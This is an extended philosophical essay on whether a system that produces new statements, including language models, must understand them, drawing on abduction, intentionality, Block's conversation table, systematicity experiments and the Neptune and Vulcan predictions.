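# Must a system understand the new statements it produces? Intentionality, fabrication and machine conjecture

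## What does it mean to go beyond the information given?

To go beyond the information given is to arrive at a statement that one's information neither contains nor implies. A driver does this when he meets a long queue on a country road and supposes there has been an accident, and so does a doctor who diagnoses a disease after hearing about a cough. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, seem to do it too. They produce statements that appear nowhere in the text they were trained on, including guesses about things nobody has observed and reports of things that do not exist. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what the ability requires. Some hold that whoever produces a new statement must mean something by it and understand it, and perhaps must be conscious. Others think it is possible to produce a statement without understanding it.

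The phrase comes from the American psychologist Jerome Bruner, who read a paper with that title at the University of Colorado in 1955 and published it two years later. Bruner began with the example that people given "white" and "black" immediately think of "opposite", and people given "white" and "opposite of" think of "black", though they haven't been shown that word. He held that nothing is more typical of mental life than adding to what is given in this way.

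Shan, Tsai and Kao (2022), in *J. Bruner 1950年代四項著作述要及其教學意蘊*, a study of Bruner's writings from the 1950s, identify three ways of going beyond the information given. The simplest is classifying a thing. A person who has learned the defining attributes of a class can decide whether a new object belongs to it, and can then infer that the object has properties nobody has checked. Another is filling gaps. A reader of English who sees P\*YC\*OL\*GY can supply the three missing letters by knowing which letters tend to go together. The most ambitious is building a theory, which Bruner regarded as an act of invention. A theory organizes old and seemingly unrelated findings and yields predictions that people can test.

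On Bruner's account, people can go beyond the information given because they have a coding system, a set of general categories built up from earlier cases. A person fits the new case into the system and then "reads off from the coding system additional information" (Bruner, quoted in Davies, 2000). Someone who has learned the sequence right, left, right, left will learn left, right, left, right faster than a beginner, because the first task taught them alternation as well as that particular series of turns. Coding systems can't be observed directly, so Bruner inferred them from what people had in front of them and what they did next. Awareness is not part of the definition.

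Bruner also quoted a difficulty raised by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. If people are thinking whenever their interpretation of evidence includes features that the senses did not supply, then every human use of evidence counts as thinking, because nobody has ever found one without such features. This bothered Bartlett because it made the subject boundless. The definition creates a different problem for machines, since a machine that filled in a missing letter would count as thinking by stipulation.

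### Four grades of novelty

The least a producer can add is new wording. Someone who has read that Neptune is the eighth planet from the Sun may write that, counting outward, Neptune comes after seven others. That wording may be new, but the source already implied the claim. A statement that is novel in the stricter sense neither appears in the producer's input nor follows from it by deduction, so a paraphrase does not qualify.

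A claim about something unobserved goes beyond the information given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of a person who enters the kitchen one morning, finds breadcrumbs, jam and an empty milk carton on the table, and concludes that a house-mate had a snack in the night. Nobody saw the snack, and the crumbs do not strictly imply it, since a burglar might have eaten there instead.

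A fabrication is a novel statement that someone presents as fact with nothing to support it. Suppose a tour guide has no idea who designed the town bridge but answers "Thomas Harker, in 1841" without hesitating. The guide has fabricated the answer, even if it happens to be right, so a fabrication need not be false. When a language model does the same, AI researchers usually call it a hallucination. A familiar example is a reference to an article that nobody wrote.

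A conjecture is a new statement that someone puts forward as possibly true and open to testing. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus, the outermost planet they knew, strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently suggested that an eighth planet was pulling at Uranus, rather than blaming the theory. Astronomers found Neptune soon afterward.

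Whether a statement is a conjecture or a fabrication depends on the speaker's grounds for it and how the speaker presents it, so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone. "There is a planet beyond Uranus" was a conjecture when Leverrier proposed it. If a fortune-teller had announced the same thing as fact that year, it would have been a fabrication.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) distinguished three kinds of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* illustrates with an urn of balls. Deduction starts from the premises that every ball in the urn is red and that a certain handful came from the urn, and concludes that the handful is red. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. Induction runs from a sample to a population. If a handful from the urn is red, we infer that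 every ball in the urn is red. Peirce called the third kind abduction, and it is an educated guess. If every ball in the urn is red and we find a handful of red balls on the table, we infer that the handful presumably came from the urn. Philosophers call induction and abduction ampliative because their conclusions go beyond what the premises contain, which is also why true premises can lead to a false conclusion. In present-day usage, induction relies on frequencies alone, whereas abduction appeals to what would explain the evidence. New evidence can also undo an abduction without refuting any of its premises.

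Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*). It begins with a surprising fact. If a hypothesis would make that fact unsurprising, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. In the case of Neptune, the surprising fact was that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and the hypothesis was that there was an eighth planet. A scientist then uses deduction to work out what else should be true if the hypothesis holds, such as where an astronomer should point a telescope, and induction to judge the hypothesis by how many of those consequences are confirmed.

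In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt found a gap in Peirce's account of abduction. The hypothesis already appears in the second premise, so whoever draws the inference must have thought of it beforehand. Frankfurt considered whether abduction might instead pick out the guesses that deserve a test, but he doubted that it would rule out many, since infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Peirce's behalf that perhaps only a few of them would explain the fact satisfactorily. That may answer Frankfurt's doubt, but it doesn't explain where the guesses come from, which is the most important question when a machine is guessing.

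### Aboutness and experience

Adams and Leverrier made calculations about a planet that nobody had identified. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality, and beliefs, sentences and calculations all have it. It has no special link to intending to do something. A fear of dogs is about dogs, though the frightened person may have no plans. The German philosopher Franz Brentano revived the idea from medieval philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He claimed that every mental phenomenon has an object and that no physical phenomenon does. In a judgment, something is affirmed or denied, and in a desire, something is desired.

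Road maps and printed sentences seem to contradict the second half of the claim, since they are physical and are about things. The usual answer is that their aboutness is derived from the people who use or interpret them. A traveller's belief that the station lies to the north is about the station whether or not anyone interprets the traveller, so it has original intentionality. Much of the dispute over machines concerns whether their words could ever have more than derived intentionality. The philosopher John Searle argued that they could not, using the Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book.

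"About" also covers two things that need separate names, content and reference. The content of a state or sentence is what it represents as being so, whether or not it is so. Reference is the relation between an expression and the particular thing it picks out. The sentence "the eighth planet is made of iron" has false content, but its first three words still refer to Neptune.

Consciousness also has two senses, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Block gave the example of a person deep in conversation who suddenly notices a drill in the street and realises that the noise has been going on for some time. He suggested that the person experienced the noise all along but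 gained access to it only on noticing it. Many people picture a talking machine as the opposite case, with access but no experience.

### Four senses of understanding

In a 2022 survey of language processing researchers, about half agreed that a model could learn to understand language, in some non-trivial sense, from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), cites this result along with Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's suggestion that the question may have no single answer because there are different kinds of understanding.

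Understanding a new statement can mean at least four things. A schoolchild who knows what planets are, and what pulling is, knows what the words "An eighth planet is pulling Uranus off its course" mean, even if the child thinks the sentence silly. This is linguistic understanding. Having beliefs and intentions with that content requires more. Leverrier believed that there was such a planet and intended other astronomers to take the idea seriously.

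Explanatory understanding is a grasp of why the claim would be true, in this case how a body of a certain mass in a certain place would produce just those deviations. Most people who sincerely believe in Neptune's pull could not show this. Conscious understanding is the experience of grasping something, as when the point of a proof becomes clear on the third reading. A translator may render a physics paper correctly, and so have linguistic understanding, without believing the paper or being able to explain it. People disagree about whether conscious understanding can be missing when all the other kinds are present.

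### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to more than a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, its makers collect a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The makers then train the model on instructions paired with good answers, and later reward it for answers of the kind people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, for answers that pass an objective check. To produce text, the finished model takes a prompt and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, often with some randomness,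 adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model therefore continues from its own earlier words, rather than only from real text as in the first stage of training.

For a language model, "input" has to include the training text and the prompt, along with any files or search results supplied with the prompt. The model can repeat training text word for word, and developers delete duplicate documents partly to prevent this. But it can also produce new strings, because it favours probable continuations, and a continuation can be probable even if it has never occurred before.

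### An argument in five steps

Someone who thinks that a machine must understand the new things it says, and must even be conscious, might argue as follows.

1. The system produces a statement that its input did not contain.
2. So the system supplied the content of the statement.
3. Supplying content requires representing what the statement is about.
4. Whatever represents in this way understands.
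5. Understanding requires consciousness.

Step 1 rests on comparing the output with the input. "Contain" must cover whatever follows from the input by deduction, or a mere paraphrase would be enough to start the argument. In step 2, the content must have come from somewhere, and the comparison has ruled out the input. Step 3 requires original intentionality, because a printed page has derived intentionality and supplies no new content. Step 4 moves from intentionality to understanding, in one or more of the four senses, and step 5 moves from understanding to phenomenal consciousness.

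Many people accept steps 1 to 4 and reject step 5. They think a system could represent a planet, have beliefs about it and work out why it must be there without there being anything it is like to be that system. People who accept all the links between the steps can still reason in either direction. One person, struck by a machine's new statement, concludes that the machine is conscious. Another is sure that no such machine is conscious, and infers that it therefore can't understand, so it can't represent anything, so it has no content of its own. This person concludes that the statement must have been in the input after all, or that the machine never made a statement.

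## Does the ability to say new things show that a speaker thinks?

According to step 2 of the argument, if the content of a new statement was not in the input, the system must have supplied it. People took new speech as the sign of a thinker long before there were computers. (Thinking here means having thoughts and reasoning with them, with or without conscious experience.) René Descartes relied on this idea in Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), in a passage about how to tell a person from a machine built to look like one, which Chomsky (2009) quotes in *Creative aspect of language use*. Descartes could easily imagine a machine that utters words, even words that suit what someone does to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out in pain when you touch it in another. But he could not imagine a machine arranging its words in different ways to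 give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do".

Descartes added a test of action. He argued that a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, because reason can be used on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it does. He thought no real machine could hold enough of these arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life, so his case against thinking machines was partly a claim about storage.

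The linguist Noam Chomsky turned Descartes's observations into a description of ordinary speech, which he called the creative aspect of language use. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi (2024) describes its three features. Speech is unbounded, since people can make any number of sentences with different meanings from a finite stock of words. Stimuli don't control it, so someone who sees a red chair may say "red" or "chair", or may start talking about an aunt. It is also appropriate to the situation, since listeners recognise the remark as fitting and might have said something like it themselves. Speech must have all three features at once. A stream of random words is unbounded and not controlled by stimuli but isn't appropriate to the situation, while a doorbell's ring is appropriate but is controlled by the press of the button.

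Carchidi argues that language models are unbounded only in the weak sense that they can combine words without limit. A prompt sets a model going, and the model can't decline to continue unless someone has programmed it to do otherwise. Its answers are appropriate because its developers trained it to give people what they want. Carchidi calls this kind of appropriateness functional and distinguishes it from the appropriateness of human speech. But two speakers could give the same fitting answer, one freely and the other under the control of a stimulus, and a listener couldn't tell the difference from the conversation. Chomsky observed that we usually can't identify the stimulus for a remark until we have heard the remark, so it is also hard to show that people are free of such control. Carchidi accepts that searching for this kind of creativity in machines that only respond to prompts is nearly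 self-defeating. If appropriateness depends on what caused the answer, Descartes's test no longer works as a test of what a machine says.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace objected to machine originality in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In the same notes she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, and she set out the steps by which it could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many parts of mathematics. Such results might be new to everyone, but they follow by deduction from the numbers and operations that people put in, so they are not novel statements in the strict sense.

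Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wondered whether anybody could be sure that their original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He then considered the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise, and reported that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated in a hurry. He expected a critic to say that the surprise was his own creative act and that the machine deserved no credit for it. He replied that being surprised takes as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book.

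Turing also pointed out that the complaint rests on the mistaken assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind has all its consequences in mind. He was right that working out consequences is worth something. But a surprise depends on what the observer has failed to work out, so even a very simple device can be surprising. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program of his on the Manchester computer that took in a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one, yet nobody would say that the program was thinking.

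Turing also suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and he noted that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Lovelace's description would no longer fit, since nobody would have known how to order what the machine went on to do. He also thought it wise to give the machine a random element, because trying solutions at random can be better than going through them in order. A modern language model is roughly this kind of machine, and no one orders it to write a particular sentence. But that does not show that the machine supplied the sentence's content, and a far simpler learner makes this clear.

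### Sentences from word pairs

Take two sentences, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat saw the bird", and count which word follows which, treating the start and end of a sentence as if they were words. The word "the" occurs four times, and the next word is "dog" once, "cat" twice and "bird" once. To write a sentence, a program begins at the start and keeps picking the next word at random in proportion to these counts until it reaches an end. This is how it can arrive at "the dog chased the bird":

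| Step | What followed in the two sentences | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| start, then "the" | the, the | 1 |
| "the", then "dog" | dog, cat, cat, bird | 1/4 |
| "dog", then "chased" | chased | 1 |
| "chased", then "the" | the, the (after "chased" and "saw" alike) | 1 |
| "the", then "bird" | dog, cat, cat, bird | 1/4 |
| "bird", then end | end | 1 |

Multiplying the factors gives 1 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16. The program is just as likely to repeat "the dog chased the cat", at 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, where the last factor is the chance that the sentence ends after "cat". It repeats one of its two sources an eighth of the time, and half of its outputs are just "the cat" or "the bird". Its outputs have no maximum length, because the program can return to "the" any number of times. For example, it writes "the dog chased the cat saw the bird" with probability 1/64.

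"The dog chased the bird" is a novel statement by the definition in step 1, since neither source contains or implies it. (A later section discusses whether a sentence made this way means anything.) Yet it would be odd to say that the program supplied the content, because the words and their usual neighbours came from the sources, a random draw joined them, and a reader who knows about dogs and birds takes the result as a claim. Step 2 allows only two origins for content, the input and the system, but the origin of this sentence is more mixed. The example also counts against the reverse argument, that a machine without understanding can only repeat its input.

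### A table of conversations

A judge would soon realise that the word-pair program is not a person. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that would never give itself away. A huge team of programmers first lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party's remarks are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block held that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to anything, which Descartes thought no machine could do.

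The obvious objection is that the table would be too large to exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a single twenty-word message can take 10,000^20 = 10^80 forms, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish, so Block counted only sentences that make sense. He took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, arbitrarily assumed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations.

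Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says, and a single coherent counterexample refutes a definition. Some people would amend the definition to require that an intelligent system also avoid a combinatorial explosion. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on how the system arrives at its replies.

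Block's answer is that the programmers supplied the content of those replies. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But Block thought that if people built general mechanisms for learning and solving problems into a machine, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'.

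If the input in the example is only what the judge types, the replies are new and step 1 is true, but step 2 is false because the programmers supplied the content. If the input also includes the stored table, it already contains every reply, so step 1 is false. A remark that is new to the listener may already be stored in the machine, which is why a language model's training text counts as input.

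Descartes's test still has some value as evidence despite Block's reply. A definition has to hold in every possible case, but evidence only has to be reliable in the actual world, where nobody can build the table. A language model with a trillion (10^12) parameters falls far short of 10^1500. If such a model can answer a wide range of questions sensibly, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. The strength of this evidence depends on how long and searching the conversation is. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

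### Systematicity and the Generality Constraint

The word-pair program can write "the dog chased the cat" but can never write "the cat chased the dog", because "chased" did not follow "cat" in either source. By contrast, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988. They called this systematicity. They explained that the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts according to rules, so anyone able to form one of these thoughts is able to form the other. They used this to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They allowed that a network that learned only associations might happen to behave systematically, but nothing in its design would guarantee it.

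Gareth Evans had already made a related demand in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his Generality Constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a concept of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about. Evans exempted properties of the wrong category, so nobody has to be able to think that the number seven is asleep. He was stating what it takes to have a thought at all, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing a fact about minds that a theory has to explain.

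Both ask for more than new sentences, or even a full set of them. A program that fills the gaps in "the ___ chased the ___" with any two animals will write every sentence of that form without thinking about any animal. For Evans, every thought about dogs must draw on the same grasp of what a dog is. Someone with that grasp who learns that the dog chased the cat can tell that something chased the cat and that the dog was moving. The test is therefore more useful for catching failures than for confirming thought. If a speaker says that the dog chased the cat but cannot make sense of the cat chasing the dog, we have good reason to doubt that the speaker was thinking about a chase.

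### How well do neural networks recombine what they know?

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that an ordinary neural network could learn to generalise systematically by training on many small invented languages. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, trained a network of the same kind and examined what it had learned. For each language, the network receives fourteen worked examples, in which some nonsense words stand for colours and others for operations, and must then translate new phrases. If "dax" means red, "wif" means blue, and f swaps whatever is on either side of it, then "dax f wif" translates as "blue red". The network translated 95.2% of 2,000 new phrases correctly.

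Most of the new phrases put new words into familiar patterns, so that result may not show systematicity. The researchers then gave the network examples of f together with another operation, g, that keeps things in order, including some that combined the two. When they asked it to translate phrases that used f, then g, then f again, it got none right in languages that listed the rule for f before the rule for g, although it made no mistakes on phrases of the same length that used f three times. About 80% of its answers were what three uses of f would have produced. Yet when the researchers asked about the inner and outer parts of such a phrase separately, the network answered both correctly at least 98.8% of the time. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it recombines familiar patterns and has not learned the rules. Nobody has yet tested people on the same phrases, so the result does not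 show that people would do better.

A puzzle with moves instead of words gave a similar result. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven networks to turn one six-by-six board of digits into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating small blocks. Any sequence of moves that produced the target board counted as correct. The largest network solved 79.6% of 4,800 new, randomly generated puzzles. It solved only 55.3% of another 4,800 designed so that moves often cancelled or hid one another's effects, and 15.8% of the hardest third of these. The hardest puzzles used nine to twelve moves and the training puzzles at most nine, but the gap between the two sets also appeared at lengths the network had trained on. When the researchers limited the interference between moves, the success rate returned to about the level of the random puzzles.

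These networks are small, the largest in the puzzle study having 88 million parameters, and they had to answer without writing out any working. Working in steps can make a large difference. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), networks that answered directly scored 0% on some unseen combinations of familiar functions, while networks that worked step by step stayed close to perfect. The direct networks did well in other settings, but there the supposedly new combinations were equivalent to ones they had already seen. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) analyses mathematically how much working in steps can help. If a task has five steps and ten options at each step, there are 10^5 = 100,000 possible tasks. A network can in theory master all of them after training on a number of tasks that grows roughly in proportion to the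 number of options per step. So the failures don't prove that neural networks can't be systematic, but they do show that a high score on new items may be weak evidence until someone has checked in what way the items were new.

### Which new statements are evidence of thought?

A new string of words is no evidence of thought, because a table of word counts can produce one. A surprising answer is no evidence either, since the surprise depends on what the listener expected. A sensible answer to an unexpected question is some evidence, and it becomes stronger as the questions range more widely, because stored replies and simple tricks stop working. Turing gave the example of an examiner questioning the author of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the author says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then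 suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers also ask about variations on a statement to find out whether a pupil has understood it or merely learned it by heart, much as Evans's constraint would suggest.

The best evidence that a speaker thinks comes from changing the speaker's information and seeing whether the new statement changes in the right way. If Uranus had strayed from its orbit differently, Leverrier would have pointed astronomers to a different part of the sky. A word-pair program trained on astronomy books might also write that an eighth planet is pulling on Uranus, but new measurements would affect the odds of that sentence only by changing which words appeared next to each other in the books.

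Step 2 therefore doesn't follow from step 1. It needs a further premise, that the system arrived at the statement by general procedures of its own that respond to the content of the input. That premise is true of Leverrier and false of the word-pair program, and for a language model we have to test it case by case. Even where it holds, we still have to show that the system represents what its statement is about, which in Leverrier's case was a planet nobody had knowingly observed.

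## How can a statement be about something that does not exist?

Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune on the night he received Leverrier's letter predicting its position, within one degree of where Leverrier had calculated it would be. By 1859, thirteen years later, Leverrier had worked out that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving around the Sun faster than Newton's theory allowed, by 38 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century. He concluded that a planet, or a group of asteroids, was pulling on Mercury from inside its orbit. A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault then reported that he had seen a small object cross the face of the Sun that March. Leverrier visited him, believed him, and announced the discovery of the planet Vulcan.

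Astronomers searched for the planet Vulcan for decades, but it does not exist. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without it.

Leverrier reasoned the same way both times. "Vulcan orbits inside Mercury" also seems to have had content, since astronomers knew where to point their telescopes. But according to step 3 of the argument, supplying content requires representing what the statement is about, and there was no Vulcan for this statement to be about.

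### Objects in the mind and objects that don't exist

A thinker must exist to think, but can think about something that does not exist. Neptune, by contrast, can't pull on Uranus unless both planets exist. Brentano observed this difference in 1911, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes, and so suggested calling thought "quasi-relational".

In 1874 Brentano had placed the object of a mental state inside the state itself, and he called this intentional inexistence. The "in" means "inside", so the term does not mean non-existence. Crane, in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, complains that analytic philosophers in particular have misread Brentano. On the 1874 view, "Vulcan orbits inside Mercury" expresses a judgment that affirms an object contained in the judgment itself. This treats Vulcan and Neptune alike, but it wrongly places Neptune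 inside a mental state, when the planet Leverrier had been thinking about was in the sky, where Galle found it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brentano later accepted that the object of a thought may lie outside consciousness and may not even exist.

Brentano's student Alexius Meinong built a theory of such objects. He seems to have held that for any group of properties there is an object that has them, and that only some of these objects exist. On this view, Vulcan is a planet that orbits the Sun inside Mercury's orbit but does not exist. The sentence is about Vulcan and is true, and Leverrier's only mistake was to think that Vulcan existed. The theory helps explain the search because it lets us say there was something the astronomers were looking for.

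Bertrand Russell objected that Meinong's theory also commits us to round squares. And if any group of properties defines an object, we can add existence to the group, and then an existing planet inside Mercury's orbit ought to exist. Terence Parsons answered this in 1980 by treating existence as a special kind of property that can't help to define an object. Another difficulty is that a planet that really orbited there would pull on Mercury, and no planet there does. Meinong's student Ernst Mally proposed that such objects don't have their properties in the usual way, and Edward Zalta developed the idea. For Zalta, Vulcan is an abstract object that "encodes" being a planet, roughly as a job advertisement specifies ten years' experience without having any. "Vulcan orbits inside Mercury" is then true if it means that Vulcan encodes orbiting there, but false if it means that Vulcan actually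 orbits there.

### Names as descriptions

Russell's own solution, in 1905, was to deny that the sentence is about Vulcan at all. He thought that ordinary names are abbreviated descriptions. Suppose "Vulcan" is short for "the planet that causes the excess in Mercury's motion". Write V*x* for "*x* is a planet that causes the excess" and O*x* for "*x* orbits inside Mercury". The sentence then becomes

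∃*x* [V*x* ∧ ∀*y* (V*y* → *y* = *x*) ∧ O*x*]

In words, some planet causes the excess, no other planet does, and that planet orbits inside Mercury. This is false because no planet causes the excess. "Vulcan does not exist" is true for the same reason, and it can be true without there being a Vulcan for it to be about. The German logician Gottlob Frege would have disagreed that the first statement is false. He held that a name has a sense, a way of presenting its bearer, as well as a reference. For Frege, a sentence with an empty name can still express a thought, but it is neither true nor false.

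Sometimes we cannot think of a description to replace a name. In "On What There Is" (1948), W. V. O. Quine handled such cases by turning the name into a verb, so that Pegasus becomes the thing that "pegasizes". By the same method, our sentence claims that exactly one thing vulcanizes and that its orbit lies inside Mercury's. This shows that a name can be meaningful without a bearer, although it would not have helped astronomers look for Vulcan.

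Russell's method of replacing names with descriptions also has trouble with the fact that astronomers searched for Vulcan. It turns this fact into the claim that there is a planet they searched for, which is false. Quine later suggested treating a search as an attempt to find something. On this reading, the astronomers tried to find a planet inside Mercury's orbit, and they could try whether or not there was one.

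### Kripke on Neptune and Vulcan

Saul Kripke argued that names are not abbreviated descriptions, and in *Naming and Necessity* he used Neptune as an example. Leverrier could have introduced the name for whatever planet was disturbing Uranus. But if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, the planet would not have disturbed Uranus and would still have been Neptune. So the description picks out the planet without giving the meaning of the name. Supporters of direct reference, a theory that drew on Kripke's work, concluded that the planet itself is part of what a sentence about Neptune expresses.

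There is no planet for the name "Vulcan" to refer to. In his 1973 lectures, published in 2013 as *Reference and Existence*, Kripke was inclined to say that a sentence with an empty name expresses no proposition. We can still deny that Vulcan exists, because there is no true proposition that it does. A novelist, by contrast, only pretends to refer to someone, but Kripke held that the novelist does create a fictional character, which is an abstract thing and not a person. We might similarly say that Leverrier's theory created a hypothetical planet, but a hypothetical planet doesn't orbit anything. So on Kripke's view, "Vulcan orbits inside Mercury" lacks the kind of content that "Neptune orbits outside Uranus" has.

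Leverrier seems to have understood the Vulcan sentence as well as the Neptune one. The day before Galle looked, Leverrier's figures and expectations would have been the same even if Neptune had not been there, and presumably his experience would have been too. He knew what both sentences meant, and he believed both. He could explain how a planet of a certain mass would make Mercury drift as it does, so he understood why the Vulcan claim would be true, although he was wrong about why Mercury drifts.

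Some philosophers, including Gareth Evans and John McDowell, hold that certain thoughts can't exist unless their objects do. They could say that Leverrier only seemed to himself to be thinking about a particular planet. But he still had the thought that some planet was pulling on Mercury from inside its orbit, and that was enough to base a search on. A thought can therefore have content without referring to anything, so step 3 can't require a connection to an existing thing. It has to allow for states that represent something as being so when it isn't.

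### Why causes alone leave no room for error

Causal theories of content start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the appeal of this idea with a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

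Vulcan never caused anything, so a causal theorist might appeal to laws instead, since there could be a law that unicorns would cause thoughts of unicorns even if there aren't any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this won't work for Vulcan, because laws connect properties and Vulcan was meant to be an individual. The more promising answer is that the thought has parts. Leverrier had dealt with real planets, including Mercury, and could combine those ideas to think of a planet inside Mercury's orbit. This is much like Russell's treatment of names, applied to thoughts.

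Lescarbault's case raises a harder problem. In March 1859 he saw something, perhaps a sunspot, and took it for a planet. On the crudest causal theory, a state represents planets only if planets and nothing else cause it. If it was a sunspot, then sunspots as well as planets can cause the state, so the theory implies that the state means "planet or sunspot" and that Lescarbault was right. The same reasoning turns every mistake into a truth. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and the usual example is someone who takes a fox in poor light for a dog. The problem also arises where nobody makes a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs, and the theory has to explain why their thought isn't about the question.

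One repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. Fodor replied that even if a state means "dog" in good light, we need a reason to deny that it means "dog or fox" in bad light. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed counting only what causes the state while the creature is learning. But a fox that appeared just before the learning ended would have caused it too, so perhaps the creature learned "dog or fox". Saying that the teacher meant dogs doesn't help, because the theory was supposed to explain meaning without relying on anyone's intentions.

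### Dretske's bacteria and Fodor's laws

Dretske tried again in "Misrepresentation" (1986). He started from signs that can't be false. Smoke, for example, means fire in this sense only if there is a fire. Feser (2010) explains the next step with Dretske's example of a doorbell. When a faulty bell rings by itself, we still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. But the bell gets its function from us, and Dretske wanted functions that come from nature.

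Certain marine bacteria gave Dretske a possible example of a mistake that doesn't depend on human purposes. They contain tiny magnets that steer them toward magnetic north and so downward, into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. But Dretske saw a difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out. The biology fits two descriptions of the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, they indicated it wrongly. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly and the bacteria were just unlucky.

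Dretske concluded that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has states with definite content. For such a creature, there is no fixed list of nearby signals that the state could mean instead. This condition seems too strict, since it implies that senses that work from birth could never be mistaken. He later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

Fodor's alternative does not rely on functions. Foxes can make someone think "dog" only because dogs can. If dogs stopped causing the thought, foxes would stop too, but if the person learned to tell foxes from dogs, dogs would still cause it. Fodor called this one-way dependence asymmetric, and on his theory it makes the thought about dogs. Likewise, a sunspot could make Lescarbault think of a planet only because planets could.

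Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that an electrode or a drug might set off the same brain state whether or not dogs could. Another objection is that the theory must explain why foxes can set off the state only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this assumes the state's meaning, which is what Fodor wanted to explain.

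### What a state is supposed to represent

A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, since natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander apply the same idea to representation. In their approach, called teleosemantics, a state's content depends on a function that selection or learning has given to the state or to the mechanisms that use it. A misrepresentation is then a kind of malfunction or failure.

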